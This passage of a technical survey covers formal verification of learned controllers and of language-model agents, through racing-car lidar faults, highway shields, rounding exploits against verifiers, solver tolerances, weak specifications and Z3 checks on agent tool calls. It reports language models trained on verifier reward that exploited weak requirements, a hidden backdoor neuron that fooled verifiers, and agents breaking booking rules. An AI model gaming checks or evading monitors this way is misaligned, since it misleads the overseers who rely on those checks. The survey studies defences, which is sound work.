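When a laser ray hits a reflective surface at certain angles, it bounces away from the scanner, which then reports its maximum range, here 5 metres. A wall one metre away can therefore look like an opening, and the policy may steer towards it. Some rays failed to return even with the surfaces covered, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to such faults.

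Removing five rays at random near the turn reproduced the problem in simulation. The results for four networks resembled those from the real car.

| Network | Safe simulated runs with missing rays | Safe real runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer (verified) | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer (unverified) | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer (verified) | 75% | 9 of 10 |
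| TD3, 128 neurons per layer (verified) | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Adding a small margin to the lidar model would not have helped, because a missing ray can be wrong by several metres. Allowing any ray to go missing at any time would cover the fault, but it would also allow all 21 to go missing at once. The policy would then receive the same input everywhere in the hallway and could not detect when to turn, so no proof could succeed. A useful model has to describe which rays go missing, and where. Ivanov and colleagues also used two algorithms to try to train networks that tolerate the fault, but neither produced one.

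In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) learned such a description from 115 of the recorded runs. A neural network predicts which rays will go missing at a given position and heading, and the model sets those rays to 5 metres. A second network, the *denoiser*, turns a faulty scan back into a clean one before it is passed to the policy. Verisig then proved that one of the original TD3 networks, combined with the denoiser, takes the turn safely in the model with missing rays. The proof required 8,236 slices, which took about three hours each and would have taken nearly three years if run one after another.

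This proof covers a more realistic hallway, but the learned model still leaves out some real faults. For three of the four controllers, the shares of safe runs in simulation and on the real car were close (88% and 80%, 92% and 90%, and 98% and 90%). For the fourth, the model predicted that 29% of runs would be safe, but the real car had crashed every time. On some recorded scans, the steering angles computed from the model and from the real scan differed by the full 30-degree range. Waite and colleagues trained the model on all 115 runs, so they had no separate recordings to test it on. They describe all four controllers as already verified, but in the earlier study Verisig had not finished on two of them, including the one that always crashed. They left new runs with the real car for future work, so nobody knew whether the denoiser prevents crashes in the hallway.

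*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the error in what a network infers from the lidar, rather than predicting individual faults. Reflections depend on where the car is and which way it faces, so the method divides the states into regions and gives each its own bound. The reachable states are then correct with a chosen probability, and the ranges are much narrower than with bounds that depend only on time. The car in this study used a conventional controller rather than a learned one. The missing-ray fault has also become a test case for runtime monitors. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) simulates the car with three or five rays missing.

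### A highway where "brake" can mean "accelerate"

The highway study began with a written specification and a simulator, highway-env, both supplied for a research challenge. One car follows another in a single lane and must never hit it. Prebet and colleagues wrote the model from the specification and used KeYmaera X to prove a rule for safe driving.

The rule compares where the two cars would stop if both braked. Let x and v be the position and speed of the agent's car, x_o and v_o those of the car ahead, and L the length of a car. The agent's car can always brake with at least a deceleration b, and the car ahead with at most B. The distance is sufficient if

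x + v²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, b is 4 and B is 5 metres per second squared, and L is 5 metres. The agent's car needs 50 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 40, so with L added, their positions must be more than 15 metres apart. To allow coasting or accelerating, the rule adds the extra distance the agent's car could cover before its next decision. KeYmaera X proved that a car that starts at a sufficient distance and follows this rule at every decision never collides, however long the trip lasts. NCubeV then searches for states where the distance is sufficient but the network picks an action the rule forbids.

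The agents supplied with the simulator did not have the actions in the specification, where "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then moved the car towards the target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up after "braking", because its new target would be 15. The proof did not apply to these agents, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network with a setting in which its three actions brake, coast and accelerate directly.

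### Crashes that testing did not find

The new network drove flawlessly in the default simulation, but NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states in which the network broke the rule. A forbidden action does not always lead to a crash, so Prebet and colleagues started simulations from examples in these regions. They found 538 crashes in the default simulation, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they found 3,593 crashes.

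They also tested the network behind a braking car 1,000 times, always from starting conditions in which a safe driver could avoid a crash. The network crashed 996 times. It had trained in a simulator where other cars follow a model designed for studying traffic jams and seldom brake hard. Its own brakes also always worked at full force during training, although the specification allows weaker brakes.

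In the same tests, the network crashed in none of the 1,000 runs with a monitor and a fallback, and in none with a shield. Its average reward behind a braking car rose from 5.4 to 16.5 with either method. The network had never learned to handle emergency stops, but the rule already covered them.

For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made 80% of the training starts satisfy the rule's distance condition and gave the other cars a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each round. They also made the network smaller and assumed that the brakes always work at full force. This network had no crashes in 1,000 tests behind a braking car, but NCubeV found 11,059 regions in which the network broke the rule.

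| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 tests behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions where the network breaks the rule | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these, default simulation | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these, braking car ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The last two rows do not show that the second network drives worse, because NCubeV checked the first network with two cars on the road and the second with up to five. The crashes in these rows also come from starts chosen because the network breaks the rule there, whereas the 1,000 tests used random starts. Since none of those tests ended in a crash, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of random starts lead to one. If the true share were 0.1%, a network would still have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Crashes were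 rare among random starts even though thousands of dangerous starts existed, so the tests and the verification are consistent.

### When the simulator was wrong

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof, according to which braking should have kept the agent's car safe. In 181 cases in the default simulation and 40 behind a braking car, the agent's car crashed even when it made an emergency stop from the beginning.

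The cause was the simulator's arithmetic. A simulator advances in small time steps. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the simulator moves a car at the speed it had when the step began. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared should stop after 40 metres, but in this simulation it travels 41. A slower car ahead, braking at the same rate from 10 metres per second, travels 10.5 metres instead of 10. The final gap between them is half a metre too small, which is enough to turn a near miss into a collision. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the error is only 5 centimetres.

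When Prebet and colleagues used shorter steps, these impossible crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained. Without the proof, the two kinds would have been hard to tell apart, because both look like ordinary collisions in the simulator.

The disagreement between model and simulator also weakens what the crash-free shielded runs prove. Prebet and colleagues had to relax their model monitor, which tested only whether the current state satisfied the rule's distance condition. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that test because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. The theorem no longer fully covers such runs. The 1,000 runs without a crash are still good experimental evidence, with the same 0.3% bound on the crash rate as any other 1,000 crash-free runs.

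Prebet and colleagues decided in each case that the model was right and the simulator wrong, because the written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that such a specification may not always exist. The model and the simulator are also both only descriptions of a highway, and the study used no real cars, so it cannot show which is closer to real traffic.

### Robots in 2026

Newer studies have taken checked policies from simulation to physical robots, though most check less than a whole run. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a policy to steer a robot between obstacles. For each state the robot visits, their tool computes a range guaranteed to contain the policy's action when each input may be off by up to 0.01. A program then simulates nine actions from this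 range for one control interval each. The *safety rate* is the share of visited states in which none of the nine causes a collision.

After the policy was trained on a simulated TurtleBot3, He and colleagues ran it 500 times on a different robot, a Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout.

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
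| Safety rate, all states | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Safety rate, states in runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

After the transfer to the real robot, collisions became almost five times as common, while the overall safety rate did not fall. He et al. take the steady rate as a sign that the safety margins held. But the rate is an average over states, and one bad state is enough for a collision. In the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states still passed the check. The safety rate was also a poor guide to collisions in simulation. A policy trained without any safety constraint had the second-highest safety rate of the seven methods, 98.4%, but collided in 15% of runs, while another method with a lower rate, 97.4%, collided in only 4%. He et al. acknowledge that their check does not prove whole runs safe. It also assumes that the robot moves exactly as a simple model predicts,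 but the real robot's motors had delays.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides the policy into two networks. A large one interprets an instruction in everyday language, such as which goal to approach. A small one, with two layers of 32 neurons, uses that result and lidar readings to pick the action. Only the small network needs verification, and the check covers every output the large one could send it. A statistical verification tool certified 77.1% of the small network's possible inputs as safe, and a shield checks the actions it picks for the rest.

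They tested this on a physical Stretch 2 robot in 18 episodes with the shield and 18 without it. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way. It had no collisions when the shield was on, and collided in five of 18 episodes (27.8%) when it was off. If the shield made no difference, the chance that all five collisions would fall in the unshielded episodes is about 2%, so the shield probably helped. How much it helped is less certain, since 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%. The result also depends on properly calibrated safety sensors, which the racing car in the uncovered hallway effectively lacked.

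A more detailed simulator can be more useful than a stricter proof about a simpler model. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compared two neural policies with a linear controller on a physical quadrotor. The linear controller had a proof of stability, but only for a linear approximation of the quadrotor. The neural policies had only a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, they fail in at most 1% of simulated runs. By the zero-failure bound, this guarantee takes about 460 simulated runs without a failure.

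In the manufacturer's simulator, the linear controller and the two neural policies did about equally well. On the real quadrotor, the linear controller was slower, and it failed when a powerful fan blew at the aircraft. Both neural policies completed the course with the fan on, although Curcio and colleagues' guarantees did not cover it. The neural policy trained with random errors in its observations and actions flew the most smoothly.

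The statistical guarantee did not always hold in a different simulator either. Curcio and colleagues trained their policies in stages, verifying each stage's policies for a larger set of starting conditions than the last. Two quadrotor policies from the first stage passed verification in one simulator but could not complete the course in the manufacturer's simulator, while the policies from the final stage completed it.

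Curcio and colleagues put only policies with some form of guarantee on the physical machines. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) also verified their policies in simulation before testing them on a real cart-pole and quadrotor, using networks small enough for a microcontroller. Such tests can show that verified policies work on real hardware, but without unverified policies for comparison, they can't show whether verification helped to identify the ones that work. The racing-car study did include unverified networks, and the proofs made no visible difference there as long as the reflective surfaces were covered.

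## What does the guarantee assume besides the dynamics?

A proof can fail to apply to an agent even if the model of the dynamics is perfect. The computer that runs the policy rounds numbers, the solver may contain a bug, and a sensor may give a wrong reading. The formula may also permit something that its author meant to forbid.

### Rounding in the network

Z3 does its arithmetic with exact fractions. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, so the computer rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order of operations often depends on the hardware and how it divides up the work, so one network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

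A function can lose properties when it is computed with rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in their neurons. The exact function never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

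In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to proofs about image classifiers. The verifier MIPVerify had proved that small changes to certain images could not change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded. They then took the nearby image that came closest to changing the answer and made tiny random changes to its pixels. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that changed the answer despite the proof. A fast method of computing the network's layers, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

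An attacker who supplies the network can do far more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a neuron in a classifier that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the precision or the order of operations, and the network gives wrong answers when the result matches the setting the attacker chose. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another went from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one. All eight verifiers they tested missed the precision trick and the hardest of the three order tricks, although that order trick had no effect in any environment they tried.

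Rounding error seems to pose little danger to the guarantee unless someone sabotages the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, attacked a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On normally trained networks, he found no counterexamples within the usual distance of certified test images. He then sabotaged a digit classifier by adding internal constants of a million that cancel out in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certified images had counterexamples. Murray's own certifier, which also bounds the rounding error, rejected every certificate he had refuted.

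We can do something similar for a policy. Suppose rounding changes each action's score by at most r. The action the computer picks then has an exact score within 2r of the highest, so we let the formula choose any such action. A proof about this formula also covers the rounded network. For a sabotaged network, r is large and the proof fails. Finding r requires knowing the precision, the rounding rule and the possible orders of operations on the deployed machine, so an update to that machine's software can invalidate the proof.

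As another remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's weights and values to multiples of fixed steps. Every exact result is then a multiple of some number q. If the accumulated error is always below q/2, rounding to the nearest multiple of q recovers the exact result.

### Solvers that work to a tolerance

The solver may have limited precision too. No program can decide every formula that contains sines, so solvers such as dReal answer a slightly easier question. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, define a *δ-complete* solver as one that always returns one of two correct answers:

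- *unsat*: the formula has no solution.
- *δ-sat*: the formula has a solution if we loosen each of its conditions by a small number δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

Gao and colleagues proved that such solvers exist for formulas with sines and exponentials, provided every variable has a finite range. These functions are continuous, so their values on a fine enough grid determine their values everywhere in the range to within the tolerance.

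An unsat answer is as strong as one from Z3, but a δ-sat answer may be a false alarm. Suppose a heater raises the temperature by one degree and runs only at 20 degrees or below, and the room must never exceed 21. The query is

x ≤ 20 ∧ x′ = x + 1 ∧ x′ > 21

This query has no solution. But if δ is 0.001, the last condition loosens to x′ > 20.999, which x′ = 21 satisfies, so the solver may return δ-sat. A smaller δ would not help, because the room can reach exactly 21. If the limit were 21.1, the loosened query would have no solution either, and the solver would have to return unsat.

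Gao and colleagues argue that a false alarm is still informative, because a system is hardly safe in practice if a tiny change would make it unsafe. That is reasonable for a real room, but it does not show whether the original formula is satisfiable. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) treat δ-sat as inconclusive. Their system uses a language model to propose functions that certify stability or safety, and sends the conditions these functions must meet to Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal. If the solvers cannot decide a condition, the language model writes a proof, and the proof assistant Lean checks every step.

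In one example, a condition contained a cosine and unbounded variables. Z3 and Yices do not support cosines, dReal needs bounded variables, and cvc5 timed out after 30 seconds. Lean accepted the language model's third attempt at a proof. Overall, the system verified 81 of 105 test problems, including 22 that SMT solvers alone left unresolved.

### Bugs in the solver

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Jia and Rinard note that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. These tools examine program code and can account for rounding. On average, a tool gave the right verdict on 11% of the pieces and the wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of its definite verdicts was wrong.

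A sat verdict is easy to check, but to check an unsat verdict, we need a proof from the solver that a separate, simpler program can verify. For linear inequalities, the proof can be a list of numbers to multiply the inequalities by so that they add up to a contradiction. In one case of the original thermostat query, x < 20, x′ = x + 1 and x′ > 22. Adding these gives 22 < 21, which is false, so the case is impossible. The checker only has to do this arithmetic, regardless of how the solver found the numbers.

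*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) describes how the neural-network solver Marabou produces proofs. Each proof is a tree that branches wherever the solver split a neuron into an active and an inactive case, and each branch must end in a contradiction. With many splits, the proof can take up a lot of memory. Marabou also has to switch off some of its faster techniques because they do not produce proofs.

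Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network instead of the original. Their method merges neurons with similar ranges of values and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval that contains it. The final proof combines a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property with a proof that its outputs include every output of the original. The same argument transfers a proof from an abstract model to the real dynamics. Elboher and colleagues expect the combined proofs to be shorter, but left measuring this to later work.

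Other solvers can also produce proofs. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) mentions that dReal does and that a theorem prover can check its proofs. But checking a proof does not catch mistakes in translating the policy into a formula. If a program reads the network's weights in the wrong order, the solver can produce a valid proof about a different network.

### Wrong sensor readings

A policy acts on what its sensors report, so a proof that gives it the true state does not cover a faulty reading. To include the sensor, we add a variable y for the reading. The policy uses y, while the dynamics and the requirement still use the true temperature x. If the thermometer is accurate to within r degrees and the model to within ε, the thermostat query becomes

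18 ≤ x ≤ 22 ∧ x − r ≤ y ≤ x + r ∧ −ε ≤ w ≤ ε ∧ ((y < 20 ∧ x′ = x + 1 + w) ∨ (y ≥ 20 ∧ x′ = x − 1 + w)) ∧ (x′ < 18 ∨ x′ > 22)

The solver returns unsat exactly when the thermometer error and the model error add up to at most 1 degree (r + ε ≤ 1), so a thermometer error of 0.2 degrees lowered the tolerated model error from 1 degree to 0.8. For the thermometer near the heater, which reads 1.5 degrees too high, the solver returns sat. One example it can return is a room at 18.6 degrees with a reading of 20.1 and a next temperature of 17.6.

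More generally, a *set-valued sensor model* gives the set of readings that can occur in each state, and the solver may pick any of them. The set has to include every reading the real sensor could give, even faults like the racing car's missing laser readings.

For a camera, nobody can write this set by hand. Waite and colleagues used neural networks to describe the set for *mountain car*, a simulated task in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. One network produces the image for a given position, and others change its contrast or blur by any amount within a fixed range. The agent estimates its position from the resulting image. In tests with blurred images, the estimate was never off by more than 0.09, or 5% of the track. Verisig proved that the car reaches its goal for all the contrast and blur settings in the chosen ranges. The proof for contrast alone had 816 parts,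 which took an average of 13 hours each. The guarantee assumes that the networks can produce every image the camera might record, so it would not cover a dirty lens.

### Proofs from contradictory assumptions

If the assumptions in a query contradict each other, the solver returns unsat regardless of the requirement, and the proof is *vacuous*. Suppose one engineer limits the outdoor temperature u to between −10 and 10 degrees, and a colleague later adds u ≥ 15 to describe summer. No temperature satisfies both, so any thermostat passes verification, even one that always heats.

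The basic check is to leave out the negated requirement and run the query again. The answer should now be sat, and the assignment is an example of a situation that the proof covers. Z3 can also return an *unsat core*, a set of conditions that contradict each other. If the core doesn't include the negated requirement, the assumptions are contradictory.

A model can pass this check and still exclude the dangerous steps. Suppose an engineer writes that heating adds exactly one degree and, separately, that the heater never warms the room above 21. At 21.5 degrees with the heater on, the model then allows no next temperature. The thermostat that heats below 22 degrees passes verification because the model excludes every step that would take the room above the limit. The assumptions are still satisfiable, since the model works normally in colder rooms.

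We can look for such gaps by asking the solver for a state in the invariant from which the policy's action has no next state. That query can be hard to solve because it quantifies over all next states. Two easier tests are to check the model against recorded transitions and to run the safety query with a policy we know is unsafe. If the solver returns unsat for that policy, the formula is wrong.

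### Requirements that are too weak

A proof can also succeed because the requirement is too weak. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and an SMT solver checks the code against these conditions. Tan rewarded the models when the verifier accepted their programs. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak requirements instead of solving the intended tasks.

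Tan then removed the tasks with weak requirements and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's feedback. In this setting, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't show how much of the first result came from exploiting weak requirements.

The same thing could happen to a robot's policy. If training rewards the policy only for passing a collision check, a policy that never moves the robot gets the full reward.

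*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how weak a requirement is by testing it on results that the program can't produce. One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Formula A requires the result for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every number in the list. Formula B also requires the result to be in the list.

| List | Wrong result | Formula A | Formula B |
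|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The correct program satisfies both formulas, so verifying it doesn't show which formula is better. But A rejects only one of the four wrong results, while B rejects three. Huang and colleagues used the share of wrong results rejected as a reward when training models to write requirements, and those models wrote more precise requirements than models trained only to imitate examples.

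This test compares the requirement with the program rather than with what people wanted, so a requirement that perfectly describes a faulty program gets a perfect score. For an agent, someone who knows the task has to supply examples of bad behavior. For instance, if a thermostat's formula requires an average temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, a trajectory that alternates between 10 and 30 can satisfy it, even though people in the room would be uncomfortable.

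### Recording the assumptions

Safety engineers collect such assumptions in an *assurance case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe AMLAS-RL, a method for building one for a learned agent. It has six stages:

1. Describe the system and its environment, and decide which safety requirements the agent must meet.
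2. Translate these into requirements that the developers can work with.
3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and a separate verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see.
4. Train the agent and record the design decisions, including the reward.
5. Verify the agent and log the results.
6. Test it in the complete system and record its errors.

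Each stage produces documents that support the argument, and a failure can send the team back to an earlier stage. A solver proof about the thermostat could use the same documents.

| Assumption | Possible evidence | AMLAS-RL document |
|---|---|---|
| The window stays shut | A lock on the window | Description of the environment |
| The thermometer is accurate to 0.2 degrees | Comparison with a second thermometer | System description |
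| The model is accurate to 0.6 degrees | New recordings made after setting ε | Verification log |
| The solver's answer is correct | A proof checked by another program | Verification log |
| 18 to 22 degrees is the right range | Agreement from the people who use the room | Safety requirements |

AMLAS-RL assumes that the system's original safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

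Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. For the formal check, the verification team builds a probabilistic model from 5,000 simulated runs. The published definitions use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas swap them, so read literally they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results are sensible, so the mistake may be only in the paper. A more serious problem is that the team compares the 20-step limit with the average time in unsafe zones per mission, and an average of 16 steps does not rule out missions with 40.

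| | Developers' tests | Random verification tests | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed every check except the 250 tests that started near the obstacle. Its 57.6% success rate there is weak evidence of a problem, since a vehicle with a true rate of 60% would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time. The time it spent in unsafe zones is a clearer failure, because even the average exceeds the limit. The probabilistic model did not reveal this problem because it averages over all the runs used to build it. Imrie and colleagues recommend checking whether a formal model still captures the important parts of the system, and returning to stage 3 to revise the training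 and test plans before continuing with the vehicle.

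## Can solvers check agents built on language models?

A language model can also act as an agent, for example by handling refunds for an online shop. It acts through *tools*, which are functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund". When the model writes a tool call, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The language model is therefore the agent's policy, and the shop's database is part of its environment.

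An agent's language model is far too large to encode as a formula. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, and its input can be any conversation. Many companies also keep the weights of their best models secret. Researchers therefore leave the model out of the formula. Instead, a program checks each action the model proposes against written rules before running it, as a shield does for a robot.

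The tools often do not enforce the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes agents that cancel non-refundable bookings without getting an error. The rule against this appears only in the model's instructions, and the tool accepts any call with valid arguments.

### A refund agent

Suppose an agent may refund at most the price paid, and only within 30 days of delivery. Four numbers describe the state of an order:

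- p, the price paid (80 dollars)
- r, the amount refunded so far (0 dollars)
- d, the day of delivery (day 100)
- t, today (day 120)

If the agent proposes to refund m dollars, the program checks

m > 0 ∧ r + m ≤ p ∧ 0 ≤ t − d ≤ 30

The table shows four proposals in a row for this order.

| Day | Refunded so far | Proposed refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 95 | rejected, because 95 > 80 |
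| 120 | 0 | 50 | accepted |
| 121 | 50 | 40 | rejected, because 50 + 40 > 80 |
| 131 | 50 | 30 | rejected, because 31 days have passed |

The third proposal shows why the formula needs r. If it only required m ≤ p, the agent could refund the full price several times.

Since all the numbers are known, an ordinary program could do this check. A solver is useful for proving something about every possible call. If the refund tool changes r to r′ = r + m, we can ask whether an accepted call could ever push the total above the price:

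r ≤ p ∧ m > 0 ∧ r + m ≤ p ∧ r′ = r + m ∧ r′ > p

The solver returns unsat, so r ≤ p is an inductive invariant. The total refund never exceeds the price, however many calls the agent makes. The language model does not appear in the query, so the result holds whatever the model outputs.

A solver can also handle missing values safely, provided we ask whether the call can break the rule and allow the call only if the answer is unsat. Suppose the database contains no delivery date d. The solver then returns sat, because a value such as d = 50 would break the rule, and we block the call. Asking whether the call can satisfy the rule would be unsafe, because the solver would also return sat, for instance with d = 110, even though the actual date might break the rule.

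### When the record or the tool is wrong

Suppose the parcel arrived on day 85, but the courier recorded day 100. On day 120, 35 days after delivery, the program accepts a refund. The call satisfies the formula for the recorded date but breaks the shop's rule.

The model of the tool can also be wrong. Suppose the refund tool triggers a second payment of the same amount, which the model omits. After the accepted refund of 50 dollars, the customer has received 100 dollars for an 80-dollar order. As with the thermostat's open window, the transition relation does not contain this step. If the database records both payments, a model monitor can detect the mismatch after the first refund, but if the second payment goes through a separate system, later checks will still use r = 50.

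Even an accurate record can go out of date. If an employee refunds the order just after the program reads r = 0, the agent's refund can push the total refunded above the price.

### Checking each call with Z3

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, put Z3 between an airline's agent and its tools. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer conversations. This part has 50 tasks, 13 tools and a 1,242-word rules document. For each proposed call, a second language model reads the conversation and fills in the values that the rules mention. Z3 then checks whether the values, the call and the rules are compatible. If not, the program blocks the call and tells the agent which conditions conflict. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

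The check reduced the share of database-changing calls that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made slightly fewer correct calls. Overall task success rose only a little, though the agent became more consistent. Requiring success in all four attempts at a task, instead of one, lowered the success rate by 26% with the check and 40% without it.

Several things may explain why 29% of the calls were still invalid. The formulas may have omitted some rules, or the second language model may have misread the conversation. The solver also checks whether the call can satisfy the rules, so a missing value makes a call more likely to pass. Finally, the benchmark seems to compare calls with an expected list, so some of the invalid calls may have obeyed the rules but not been what the task required.

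Agent-C, a system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gets such values directly from the tools' data. It can also enforce rules about the order of calls. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before it looks up an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Z3 receives the earlier calls, the proposed call and the rules, and searches for a way to continue the run that satisfies every rule. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because it can still close the file later, but ending the run with the file open would break the rule.

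Kamath and colleagues proved that if the earlier calls comply with the formulas, any call that Agent-C lets through also complies. They tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Complied, no check | Complied, Agent-C | Succeeded, no check | Succeeded, Agent-C |
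|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333. Part of the extra time went into generating new calls to replace rejected ones.

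The theorem predicts the 100% compliance, so that result is not evidence that the formulas match the written rules. One published formula does not quite match its rule. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without requiring that the card exists. Unless the refund tool or another formula checks this, a call can satisfy the formula and still break the rule. The theorem also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, so it does not cover the employee's refund in the example above.

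### Checking a plan before it runs

An agent that discovers a rule only when a call is blocked may already have done something it can't undo. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, have the language model write a plan first. The plan is a flowchart in which the arrows are tool calls and the branches depend on their results. Nobody knows these results in advance, so a verifier has to consider every result that the tools' descriptions allow. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, whose verifier uses an SMT solver, and checks three things:

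1. Every call meets the requirements of its tool.
2. The plan cannot get stuck before it finishes.
3. Every path through the plan obeys the rules.

For example, one plan looks up a flight booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because the airline also requires the agent to check first that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. The language model then gets the error message and can try again, up to eight times.

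The agent may not follow its plan, so a monitor still checks every call during the run. It also compares each result with the tool's description and stops the run if the two don't match. In the refund example, it would stop the run after the double payment if the tool reported the true total.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks with files, documents and command lines. They found no violations of the formalised rules. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with costs in US dollars per task.

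| Tasks | Completed, no check | Completed without a violation, no check | Completed, Soteria | Cost, no check | Cost, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 0.97 | 0.43 |

In the airline and retail tasks, the agent makes a new plan after each customer message, which raises the cost. The file tasks need only one plan, which helped the agent avoid some wasted steps. Without Soteria, the agent completed more of the file tasks, but it broke a rule in more than half of the tasks it completed.

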